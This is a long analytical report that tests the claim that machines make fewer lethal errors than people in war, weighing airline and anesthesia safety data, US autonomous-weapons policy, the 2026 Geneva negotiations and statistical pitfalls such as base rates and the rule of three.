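# Human error and machine reliability in military decisions: evidence from aviation, anesthesia and other fields

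## The claim that machines err less than people in war

Armed forces increasingly use automation to search sensor data for objects, identify them, rank them as targets and, in some weapons, fire on them. Automation here means any system that does a task a person would otherwise do, whether it follows fixed rules or uses a model learned from data. The operator is the person who does the task by hand or supervises the system. One argument for handing more military decisions to automation is that people at war kill the wrong people by mistake, while machines make fewer mistakes than trained staff in some civilian jobs where mistakes can also kill.

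Soldiers can make serious mistakes in combat without being careless. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. His men were twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. They had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong position. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

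Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions between them could have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision to kill, at least in close combat on the ground. His case does not clearly support either side of the argument. Skilled and well-equipped people got it wrong, but all their information pointed the same way, and a machine with only that information would have had no better reason to hold fire. Whether automation would have prevented the shooting depends on what else it could have sensed, such as the exact positions of friendly troops.

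### The argument and its two inferences

In outline the argument runs:

1. People make lethal mistakes in war.
2. In some demanding civilian tasks, automation makes fewer mistakes than trained people do.
3. So military decisions would be safer if machines made them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons forget it and compare the machine with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further, claiming that such weapons can make the use of force more ethical if they are responsibly designed and used by experienced people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, makes the milder claim that AI can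 "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The second premise is about particular devices doing particular jobs, so whether it is true depends on the device and the job.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion needs two further inferences.

The accuracy of one component does not establish the safety of the whole system. A strike depends on sensors, maps, communication links, the software that labels objects, the people who read its output and the rules on when to fire. An accuracy figure for the software covers only the software. In an invented example, an analyst misidentifies 4 objects in every 100 and a program misidentifies 1. If the program lets a headquarters work through 1,000 objects in the time the analyst needed for 100, misidentifications rise from 4 to 10, although the program is four times as accurate. Whether this is safer depends on whether one counts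 errors per decision or errors per day. Component accuracy also gives no protection against what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a single fault, such as a wrong entry in a shared database, misleads both the machine and the person who supervises it.

The claim also infers reliability in war from reliability in civilian work. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US forces, lists causes of failure. Some also occur in hospitals and airlines, including human error, coding errors, malfunctions and faulty interaction between person and machine. Others, including jamming, spoofing and decoys, are the work of an enemy. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including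 those for which engineers did not design or test the system. A long record of safe flights or surgeries is good evidence of reliability, but war also requires robustness, because the enemy gains by pushing a system into situations its makers never tested.

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on error rates. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the replacement of a human role in killing is what needs scrutiny, and a lower error rate would not remove that concern.

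### Who decides, and what kind of decision

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In the most common usage, which the US directive shares, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Its user may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers remotely all the way to its target is not an autonomous weapon.

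The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. So even if two missiles carry identical seekers, one that homes in on a formation the operator chose is semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area for any tank of a certain model and attacks what it finds is autonomous.

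A decision support system analyzes information and makes recommendations, but a person formally decides. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets to a headquarters appears to fall outside it, even if its proposals strongly influence what happens. That gap has attracted attention since a deadly strike on a school in Iran in 2026 raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

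Another set of terms describes the person's role. Someone in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. Someone on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. People are out of the loop when none of them can intervene in time. Speed alone can cause this, so an operator with a stop button and two seconds to use it may in practice be out of the loop. The directive accounts for this by defining an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

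Errors come in two kinds, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A false alarm treats something harmless as a threat, and a miss fails to recognize a real threat. Ramos's order was a false alarm whose victims were on his own side. Any system can avoid false alarms by never firing, but it would then miss every threat. The directive explicitly rules this out, stating that minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A claim that a machine "makes fewer errors" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind, and how many of the other kind its users accept in exchange.

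How a system reaches its output also matters. Rule-based automation follows conditions that its designers wrote down, and an engineer can trace why it acted. Learned automation applies a statistical model fitted to examples, so its performance depends on how closely a new case resembles those examples. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control and certification, makes a related distinction between systems that apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data and systems that must choose under uncertainty. Its example is the Global Hawk, a large unarmed US surveillance drone that is highly automated but makes something like a choice of its own only when it loses its radio link and has to land at an emergency airfield. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, and some are old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,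 argues that autonomy itself is no longer the urgent problem. The group is more worried about the use of modern learned AI in a wider range of operations than the older, more bounded systems faced.

Automation does different kinds of work, and success at one kind is weak evidence about another. Some devices use closed-loop control to hold a quantity near a target. An autopilot holding an altitude, or a pump holding the depth of anesthesia, repeatedly measures the result, compares it with the target and adjusts its own action. A person has already chosen the target, and a deviation usually shows in the next few measurements. Other devices intervene in an emergency. An airliner's collision-avoidance system directs the pilots to climb or descend only when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers decided long beforehand what counts as too close and which maneuvers are available.

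A program that identifies targets, by labeling a radar track as hostile or a figure at a window as a fighter, has no set value to steer toward, and its users may never learn whether the label was right. Real weapons combine identification with other tasks. A missile-defense battery intervenes in an emergency, but only after a person or a program has judged that the object on the radar is a missile and not an airliner.

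### American policy: human judgment and speed

The US directive took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define that phrase, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Commanders can exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to activate the weapon. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Defense Department to define appropriate judgment throughout the engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activation.

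The directive requires testing and review but does not ban any particular weapon, a point an official stressed at its release, according to Breaking Defense. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A panel of three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different panel must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

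Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Among autonomous weapons that use lethal force, the exemption therefore applies to defensive systems that target objects and that a person can still stop. These are also the military systems most like an emergency device in a cockpit, except that they face an opponent.

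This text is under revision. The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision would raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate a poorly tested system into causing such an incident so that the United States would lose its bases in an allied country, a danger with no counterpart in medicine. It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline.

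The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also stresses speed. ARI quotes Hegseth's call for adoption at "wartime speed", and the department has moved to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that one vendor, the AI company Anthropic, rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that the association calls unprecedented.

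On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply such systems across the forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, connects the move with Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. That figure shows the importance of drones, but it is not evidence about the accuracy of machine decisions, since a person may control a drone throughout. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, with a target date of October 1, 2027. However, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it.

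MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 19 letter from the two officials in charge of the project. "Evidence will decide outcomes," they wrote, promising that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the forces buy in quantity. Combat performance is the most valuable evidence for the argument about error, but it is hard to assess because an attacker often cannot establish afterward who was at the place the weapon struck.

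### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Delegates gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, A News reported. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

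The larger camp, more than 100 states, supported a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian and the Associated Press; Ukraine, which is at war and uses drones heavily, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Part of its case concerns error, since users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians.

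Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Rival wording would have had the document mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which suits governments that think humanitarian law already covers AI weapons. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. the prohibitions had been removed and states would only "elaborate" an instrument.

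Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Løvold is more pessimistic. The convention works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can veto any later move to make the rules binding.

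## What makes a comparison between machine and operator valid

Pentagon officials have promised that evidence will decide which autonomous systems the forces buy. The evidence they need most is a comparison of error rates, and a machine can have a lower error rate than an operator for reasons that have nothing to do with better judgment. Its cases may be easier, the people it competes with may be inexperienced, or the scoring may favor it. A comparison supports the claim that the machine errs less only if it meets eight conditions:

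1. Machine and operator do the same task on the same cases.
2. They have the same information and the same time.
3. The people are competent and representative of those who do the job.
4. Someone establishes the ground truth, meaning what was really the case, independently of both.
5. Evaluators count errors per unit of exposure, such as a flight or a decision.
6. They weigh false alarms and misses by what each costs.
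7. They compare whole systems, including the people who supervise the machine.
8. They report rare severe failures as well as averages.

### Cases, information and time

Airline statistics show how much the mix of cases matters. According to Boeing's *2000 Statistical Summary* (2001), scheduled passenger jets had 0.71 serious accidents (those that killed someone or destroyed the airplane) per million departures from 1991 to 2000. All other jet flights, including charter, cargo, ferry and training flights, had 5.82. If a company tested an automated pilot only on scheduled passenger flights and compared it with the crews of all those other flights, it would find an 88 percent lower accident rate even if the automation made no difference.

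The usual division of work also gives machines the easier cases. On a typical flight of an hour and a half, cruise takes up 57 percent of the time and landing 1 percent. In Boeing's *2005 Statistical Summary* (2006), which covers 1996 to 2005, cruise accounts for 6 percent of serious accidents and landing for 46 percent. An autopilot that flies the cruise and hands over for the landing would therefore have a much better record per hour than the pilots, whatever their relative skill. Boeing also excludes sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action from its accident counts. This is sensible for an airline, but it means the best-known safety record in automation excludes losses caused by an enemy.

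Unequal information can distort a comparison and can be hard to spot. If a program identifies vehicles from radar, infrared and radio signals while an analyst sees only compressed video, the program may make fewer mistakes only because it has more sensors, and giving the analyst the same feeds might close the gap. Operators may also have information the program lacks, such as a radio call reporting that a friendly patrol has changed its route. A trial that withholds such calls to keep the data identical will understate how well operators do at work. Evaluators should use identical data to test who judges better, but if they want to know which arrangement makes fewer errors in service, they should give each side all the information it would have there.

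The time allowed also matters, because an analyst with ten minutes is a different baseline from one with ten seconds. If the job really allows only ten seconds, the short limit is fair, but designers sometimes create the shortage by having the system alert the operator late.

### Which people, and how evaluators report them

Heller's complaint that critics compare the machine with an idealized soldier concerns the human baseline, the human performance against which evaluators measure a machine. Rested specialists in a quiet office would be too strong a baseline to represent Ramos's snipers, who were twenty hours into a firefight, and students paid to do a laboratory task would be too weak to represent trained analysts. If fatigue and fear are part of the job, the human half of a trial should include them, and the machine's half should include dust, jamming and damaged sensors.

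The result also depends on how human performance is summarized, because a machine can outperform the average analyst and still do worse than the best one, or than two analysts who check each other's work.

Developers of AI models have the same difficulty with baselines, and recent guidance mostly concerns what they should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Under it, a developer who claims a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model, the developer should justify the choice. A developer with no human baseline should explain why a human comparison would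 be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

AI developers' reporting has lagged behind this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three spring 2025 reports from leading developers against it and found noticeable differences. Developers across the industry were weak at providing example test questions and at documenting elicitation, which is how testers prompt and equip a model to get its best performance. Elicitation matters to a comparison because testing a badly prompted model is like testing an untrained operator.

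*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines recommendations from many sources on AI evaluation in general into one framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication. Two of its recommendations apply directly to comparisons between people and machines. One is pre-registration, in which evaluators publish their protocol before they run the test. Without it, they can look at the results and then pick the group of people, or the measure, that makes the machine look better. The other is context validity, which means that the test should resemble the setting in which people will use the system.

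Disclosure lets a reader see that a baseline is weak, but it does not make the baseline stronger. The STREAM list would be easy to apply to a claim that targeting software outperforms analysts, since a reader would need to know how many analysts took part, how experienced they were, what they could see and how long they had.

### Ground truth and exposure

A valid comparison requires a way to establish the correct answer that is independent of both the machine and the operators. If senior analysts label the test images and all mistake a decoy for a tank, a program that correctly identifies the decoy is marked wrong. The bias favors the machine when evaluators score a controller on the same signal it uses for feedback, which is a problem in research on automated anesthesia.

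A further difficulty in war is that checking is selective. Troops may inspect a building they have struck, but they seldom inspect one they decided to leave alone. They may therefore discover a false alarm, but a miss may stay hidden unless the enemy later attacks from the building. An error rate based only on inspected cases can be too high or too low.

Error counts also need a denominator. Boeing divides accidents by departures because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight hours, miles or the number of airplanes in service. For a targeting system, the denominator could be decisions, strikes or days of operation, and the choice can reverse which of the machine and the operator has the lower error rate, as in the earlier example of the analyst and the faster program. A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers also has to use the same kinds of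 roads and crashes for both.

Even an accident rate with a good denominator does not isolate the effect of automation. Newer jets carry more automation, so a reader could easily take a chart of accident rates by jet generation as proof that automation made flying safer. Boeing used to publish such a chart but dropped it as misleading in the July 2007 edition of its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, because many other factors had contributed to the curves.

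### The claim that human error causes 70 to 80 percent of accidents

Advocates of automation often say that human error causes 70 to 80 percent of accidents, and conclude that removing people would eliminate most of the danger. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), describes how the ride company Uber applied this reasoning to urban air taxis. Uber noted that pilot error is a leading cause of deaths and inferred that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

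The percentage comes from several sources. For anesthesia, Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, cite two surveys, by Cooper and colleagues in 1978 and Chopra and colleagues in 1992, which attributed between 70 and 82 percent of incidents to the human element. For aviation, they cite a 1993 Boeing document that put crew error above 70 percent. In a 2001 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Wiegmann and Shappell give 70 to 80 percent for civil and military flying and cite three other works from the 1990s, one of them their own.

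These figures are similar, but they measure different things. Some cover accidents and others cover incidents, most of which harmed nobody. Some concern the flight crew and others any human element. Most importantly, many concern accidents in which human error played some part. If a component cracks in a storm and the crew reacts late, the accident counts as one involving human error, but it could also be counted as mechanical or weather-related. These percentages can add up to far more than 100, so the other 20 to 30 percent is not the share of accidents that would still happen if people made no mistakes.

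Boeing's own charts were narrower in scope and had lower figures. The company used the primary cause that investigators assigned to each hull loss, meaning an airplane destroyed or too damaged to be worth repairing.

| Period | Hull losses | Cause known | Flight crew the primary cause | Share of known causes | Share of all hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | 211 | 146 | 96 | 66% | 45% |
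| 1996–2005 | 183 | 134 | 74 | 55% | 40% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, since some of the unexplained losses were probably crew errors too. Boeing dropped this chart too in 2007, explaining that many investigating authorities do not name a primary cause and that naming one can mislead by oversimplifying a complex system.

The share of accidents involving human error is also a poor measure of whether operators are becoming safer. Wiegmann and Shappell report that accidents due solely to mechanical failure had fallen markedly over forty years, while those involving human error had fallen much more slowly. Suppose better engines and training cut a fleet's accidents per ten million flights from 50 to 10 for mechanical failure and from 50 to 40 for human error. Human error's share of accidents would rise from 50 to 80 percent, even though pilots had become safer.

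### Blame in hindsight

Cook and Woods object to the category of human error. They argue that calling an outcome human error means judging that someone's performance just before it was unambiguously flawed and led directly to the outcome. People make that judgment afterward, when they know how things turned out, and rarely make it about the same conduct when nothing went wrong.

One of their cases is an elderly patient with heart disease and diabetes who needed emergency surgery for a blood clot in the arm. The patient's blood pressure was 210/120 and blood oxygen was low. The anesthetist treated both, and after a dose of nifedipine the upper pressure reading fell to 90 within ten minutes, much further than intended. The operation succeeded and the patient survived, but tests showed a heart attack at some point in the emergency room or the operating room. Colleagues who reviewed the case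 judged that the anesthetist had misread how much fluid was in the patient's blood vessels. Heart failure often raises the volume, but here a diuretic and very high blood sugar had lowered it. The emergency physicians, who had given the diuretic, had apparently missed this too.

A survey would probably classify this case as human error, which would not be absurd. But that label would leave out that much of the anesthetist's treatment was appropriate and that the misleading impression began with other doctors. It also would not show that a machine would have done better. The same high blood pressure would have triggered a device programmed to lower it, and without a measurement of fluid volume, the device would have had no better warning than the anesthetist did.

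Cook and Woods distinguish the "sharp end" of a system, where pilots and physicians handle the hazard, from the "blunt end", where managers, designers and regulators set the conditions. Automation moves some human decisions from the sharp end to the blunt end. The designer who chooses an alarm threshold can also make a mistake, which is then repeated in every unit.

Wiegmann and Shappell do not reject human error as a category and want more research on it. But they call establishing the human causes of an accident "a tenuous practice at best", whereas wreckage and flight recorders yield physical evidence of a mechanical fault. *State of science*, a later review of research on human error, describes a shift in the field from an "old view" of error to a "new view", and warns that the simplicity of the term "human error" can have unintended consequences for safety and justice.

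### Counting what people prevent

If a machine replaces the operator, the accidents that operators cause go away. Those that operators now prevent come back, unless the machine prevents them too, and the machine adds failures of its own. In symbols, with A for accidents today:

accidents after replacement = A − caused by operators + prevented only by operators + caused by the new automation

The 70 to 80 percent figure is at best an estimate of the first subtraction. It doesn't cover the two additions, and few organizations collect data on them.

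Holbrook and colleagues looked for ways to identify what airline pilots and tower controllers do to keep routine work from going wrong. They cite a working group on cockpit automation, which found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights, nearly always without consequence. They interviewed pilots and controllers about their methods, then searched flight data for signs of them. In one flight, for example, the crew reset the target speed early and so avoided arriving too fast at 1,000 feet. Such actions don't generate incident reports, and pilots and controllers told the team that they saw adapting to disturbances as part of the job, not something to write up.

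The report also cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 percent fully followed the published vertical and lateral path for their arrival. Holbrook and colleagues note that the reasons are unknown; some crews may have been avoiding storms. An automated pilot built to follow the published path would be doing a different task from the one crews do, so comparing them would fail the first of the eight conditions.

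In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the US airline pilots' union, a NASA team estimated how often crews intervene to prevent accidents. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. If crews handle a malfunction on 20 percent of flights, they intervene about 126,000 times per accident. If human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, dividing by 0.8 gives the team's result of more than 157,000 interventions for each such accident.

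This is only a thought exercise, as the team says. An intervention does not necessarily prevent an accident, because many malfunctions are minor and automation could handle some of the rest. The union that published the article is also campaigning against plans to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. Still, the arithmetic gives a useful break-even point. If one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident, crews would prevent as many accidents as they contribute to. Nobody has measured the real fraction, and the fraction relevant to replacing crews is smaller, because it includes only accidents that the new automation would fail to prevent.

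The airline record reflects people and automation working together, so it doesn't show how either would perform alone. A valid comparison needs separate results for the operator alone, the machine alone and the operator working with the machine. If the military plans to field a machine with a supervisor, it should test that combination, because the supervisor may catch the machine's errors, miss them or add new ones.

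### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A detector has two separate accuracy figures. Its sensitivity is the share of hostile objects that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless objects that it correctly leaves alone. Neither is the figure an operator needs when an alarm sounds, which is the chance that this alarm is right. That chance also depends on the base rate, meaning how common hostile objects are among everything the detector examines:

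share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and let it examine 100,000 objects.

| | 1 in 1,000 hostile | Half hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 100 | 50,000 |
| Harmless objects | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 47,500 |
| Misses | 5 | 2,500 |
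| False alarms | 4,995 | 2,500 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.9% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same detector. When hostile objects are rare, about 98 of every 100 alarms are false, because the detector flags 5 percent of a very large number of harmless objects and 95 percent of a very small number of hostile ones. For even half of the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.9 percent. Testers like balanced sets of images because they learn more from each image, but the share of correct alarms in such a test may be very different from the share in a city full of civilians.

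Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the detector judges 95 percent of objects correctly in both columns. Where 1 object in 1,000 is hostile, a detector that never raised an alarm would judge 99.9 percent of objects correctly but miss every hostile one.

The base rate can also determine whether the machine or the operator is better. Suppose an operator is more cautious than the detector, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. Among 100,000 objects of which 100 are hostile, the operator misses 20 and raises 999 false alarms. The detector misses 15 fewer hostile objects but raises 3,996 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 266 times as harmful as a false alarm. When half the objects are hostile, the detector misses 7,500 fewer and raises 2,000 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about a quarter as harmful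 as a false alarm.

Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is a moral and political judgment. A false alarm may send an analyst back for a second look, which takes minutes, or it may release a missile and kill a family. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Evaluators who report only a single error rate in effect weight misses and false alarms equally, making this judgment for their readers without stating it.

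### Rare severe failures and the rule of three

An average error rate can also hide how bad the worst errors are. Suppose one system errs once in 100 decisions and each error kills one person, while another errs once in 1,000 decisions and each error kills 200. Over the same number of decisions, the second errs a tenth as often but causes twenty times as many deaths.

Severe failures are usually too rare to appear in a trial, and their absence proves less than it seems to. Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5 percent chance:

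(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system that has completed 100 trials without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 3 percent. To show a rate below one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one trial fails.

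Civil aviation can sometimes supply such numbers. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at 2 in 10 million. An automated airliner would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it does no worse. Boeing counted 19.2 million departures by the world's jets in 2005. Holbrook and colleagues note that at a rate of one fatal accident in 10 million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the accident statistics. By then thousands of other things have changed, so nobody can credit the improvement to that measure.

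No weapon will go through millions of live engagements in testing, so developers turn to simulation, where 3 million runs are practical. But those runs may not be independent. If they are small variations on 300 scenarios, and every run of a scenario ends the same way, the testers have in effect 300 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent instead of one in a million. Identical software creates the same problem in the field. A thousand drones running one program are not a thousand independent tests of how it handles a situation that none of them has met, and if the program fails in that situation, it may fail in all of them at once.

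The bound also holds only for the system and conditions that were tested. A software update produces a new system, so strictly the count of trials starts again unless engineers can show that the change does not matter. Untested conditions can be an even bigger problem. Suppose that a situation absent from the trials makes up 1 percent of real use, and that the system fails in half of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the bound that 3 million trials without a failure appeared to establish. An enemy who discovers the situation could make it far more common than that.

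## Flight automation and collision avoidance

Civil aviation has a longer record of automation in safety-critical work than any other field. Airliners have autopilots that hold the aircraft on a path and emergency systems that warn of terrain or other aircraft. Some fighters have a system that takes control from the pilot and then returns it. These systems differ in what they sense, how much they do without the crew, and whether the crew or the system has final authority. These differences explain much about when the systems save lives and when they contribute to crashes.

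### Autopilot and automatic landing

An autopilot uses closed-loop control, moving the control surfaces to hold a heading, altitude or speed that the crew or a route computer has set. Automatic landing, or autoland, works the same way with a moving target:

1. Two radio beams from the runway mark the correct approach path, one for left and right and one for up and down, usually along a 3-degree slope. Receivers on the aircraft measure how far it has strayed from each.
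2. The autopilot steers to keep both deviations near zero while the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, holds the approach speed.
3. A radio altimeter times the echo of a signal off the ground to measure height. At about 50 feet the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown, and the autothrottle cuts thrust to idle.
4. On the ground the autopilot follows the left-right beam down the middle of the runway until the crew takes over.

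For landings in thick fog, aircraft use several autopilot channels that check one another. If one channel fails, the most capable systems finish the landing on the remaining channels, while in simpler systems the autopilot disconnects and the crew lands by hand or climbs away. Either pilot can override the system at any point by disconnecting it or abandoning the landing.

Airliners have used autoland with paying passengers since 1965, when a British Trident landed automatically at London. The system works so well partly because of people on the ground. Metal objects near the antennas distort the radio beams that guide the aircraft, so controllers keep vehicles and other aircraft back when visibility is poor. Autoland has wind limits, and crews still fly most landings by hand.

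Flight automation can fail when it relies on a bad measurement. In February 2009, one radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam read minus 8 feet while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle cut thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The other radio altimeter was reading correctly, but the autothrottle did not use it. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died.

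### Terrain warning

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, usually after losing track of where the aircraft is. In the 1970s US regulators required airliners to carry a device that used the radio altimeter to measure how fast the ground was approaching and sounded an alarm if the rate was dangerous. It measured only the distance straight down, so it could not detect a steep mountain ahead until the ground had begun to rise beneath the aircraft. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, got about 12 seconds of warning. They pulled up with the speedbrakes still extended, and 159 people died in the crash.

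The modern version, the Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS), adds a stored database of terrain heights. It takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, projects the flight path forward and compares it with the surrounding terrain. If the path meets terrain, the system sounds a caution, typically 40 to 60 seconds before the predicted impact, and then a warning to pull up at about 30 seconds. It does not move the controls. US rules required it on existing airliners by 2005.

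Terrain collisions have since become very rare. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal terrain collisions fell 94 percent over the last 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights by aircraft with both a terrain warning system and a flight management system (the computer that navigates the route) rose from 68 to 99 percent.

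These figures are consistent with each other. If aircraft with the equipment never hit terrain and the rest kept hitting it at the old rate, a fall in the unequipped share from 32 percent to 1 percent would cut the overall rate by 97 percent. The comparison is rough because the accident rates are ten-year averages and the equipment shares are for single years. It also doesn't prove that the equipment caused the decline. Airlines that kept the oldest aircraft longest may also have had weaker training and flown to airports with poorer radar, and retiring those aircraft would have produced a similar decline.

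Some crews have also crashed after the system warned them. In 2010 an Airblue crew flew an Airbus A321 into hills near Islamabad despite repeated warnings to pull up, killing 152 people. In 2012, on a demonstration flight in Indonesia, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet switched the warning off, apparently believing that the database was wrong, and hit a mountain, killing all 45 people on board. The system detected the terrain in both cases, but it could not prevent the crashes because the pilots did not believe its warnings.

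### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus still publishes accident rates by aircraft generation, a type of chart that Boeing withdrew as misleading. The rates below are accidents per million flights, averaged over ten years.

| Generation | In service from | What it added | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
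| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warning | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilots' inputs go to computers, which move the control surfaces. A feature called envelope protection lets the computers override inputs that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. This protection depends on working sensors. When they fail, it can shut off and the aircraft then handles differently, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009.

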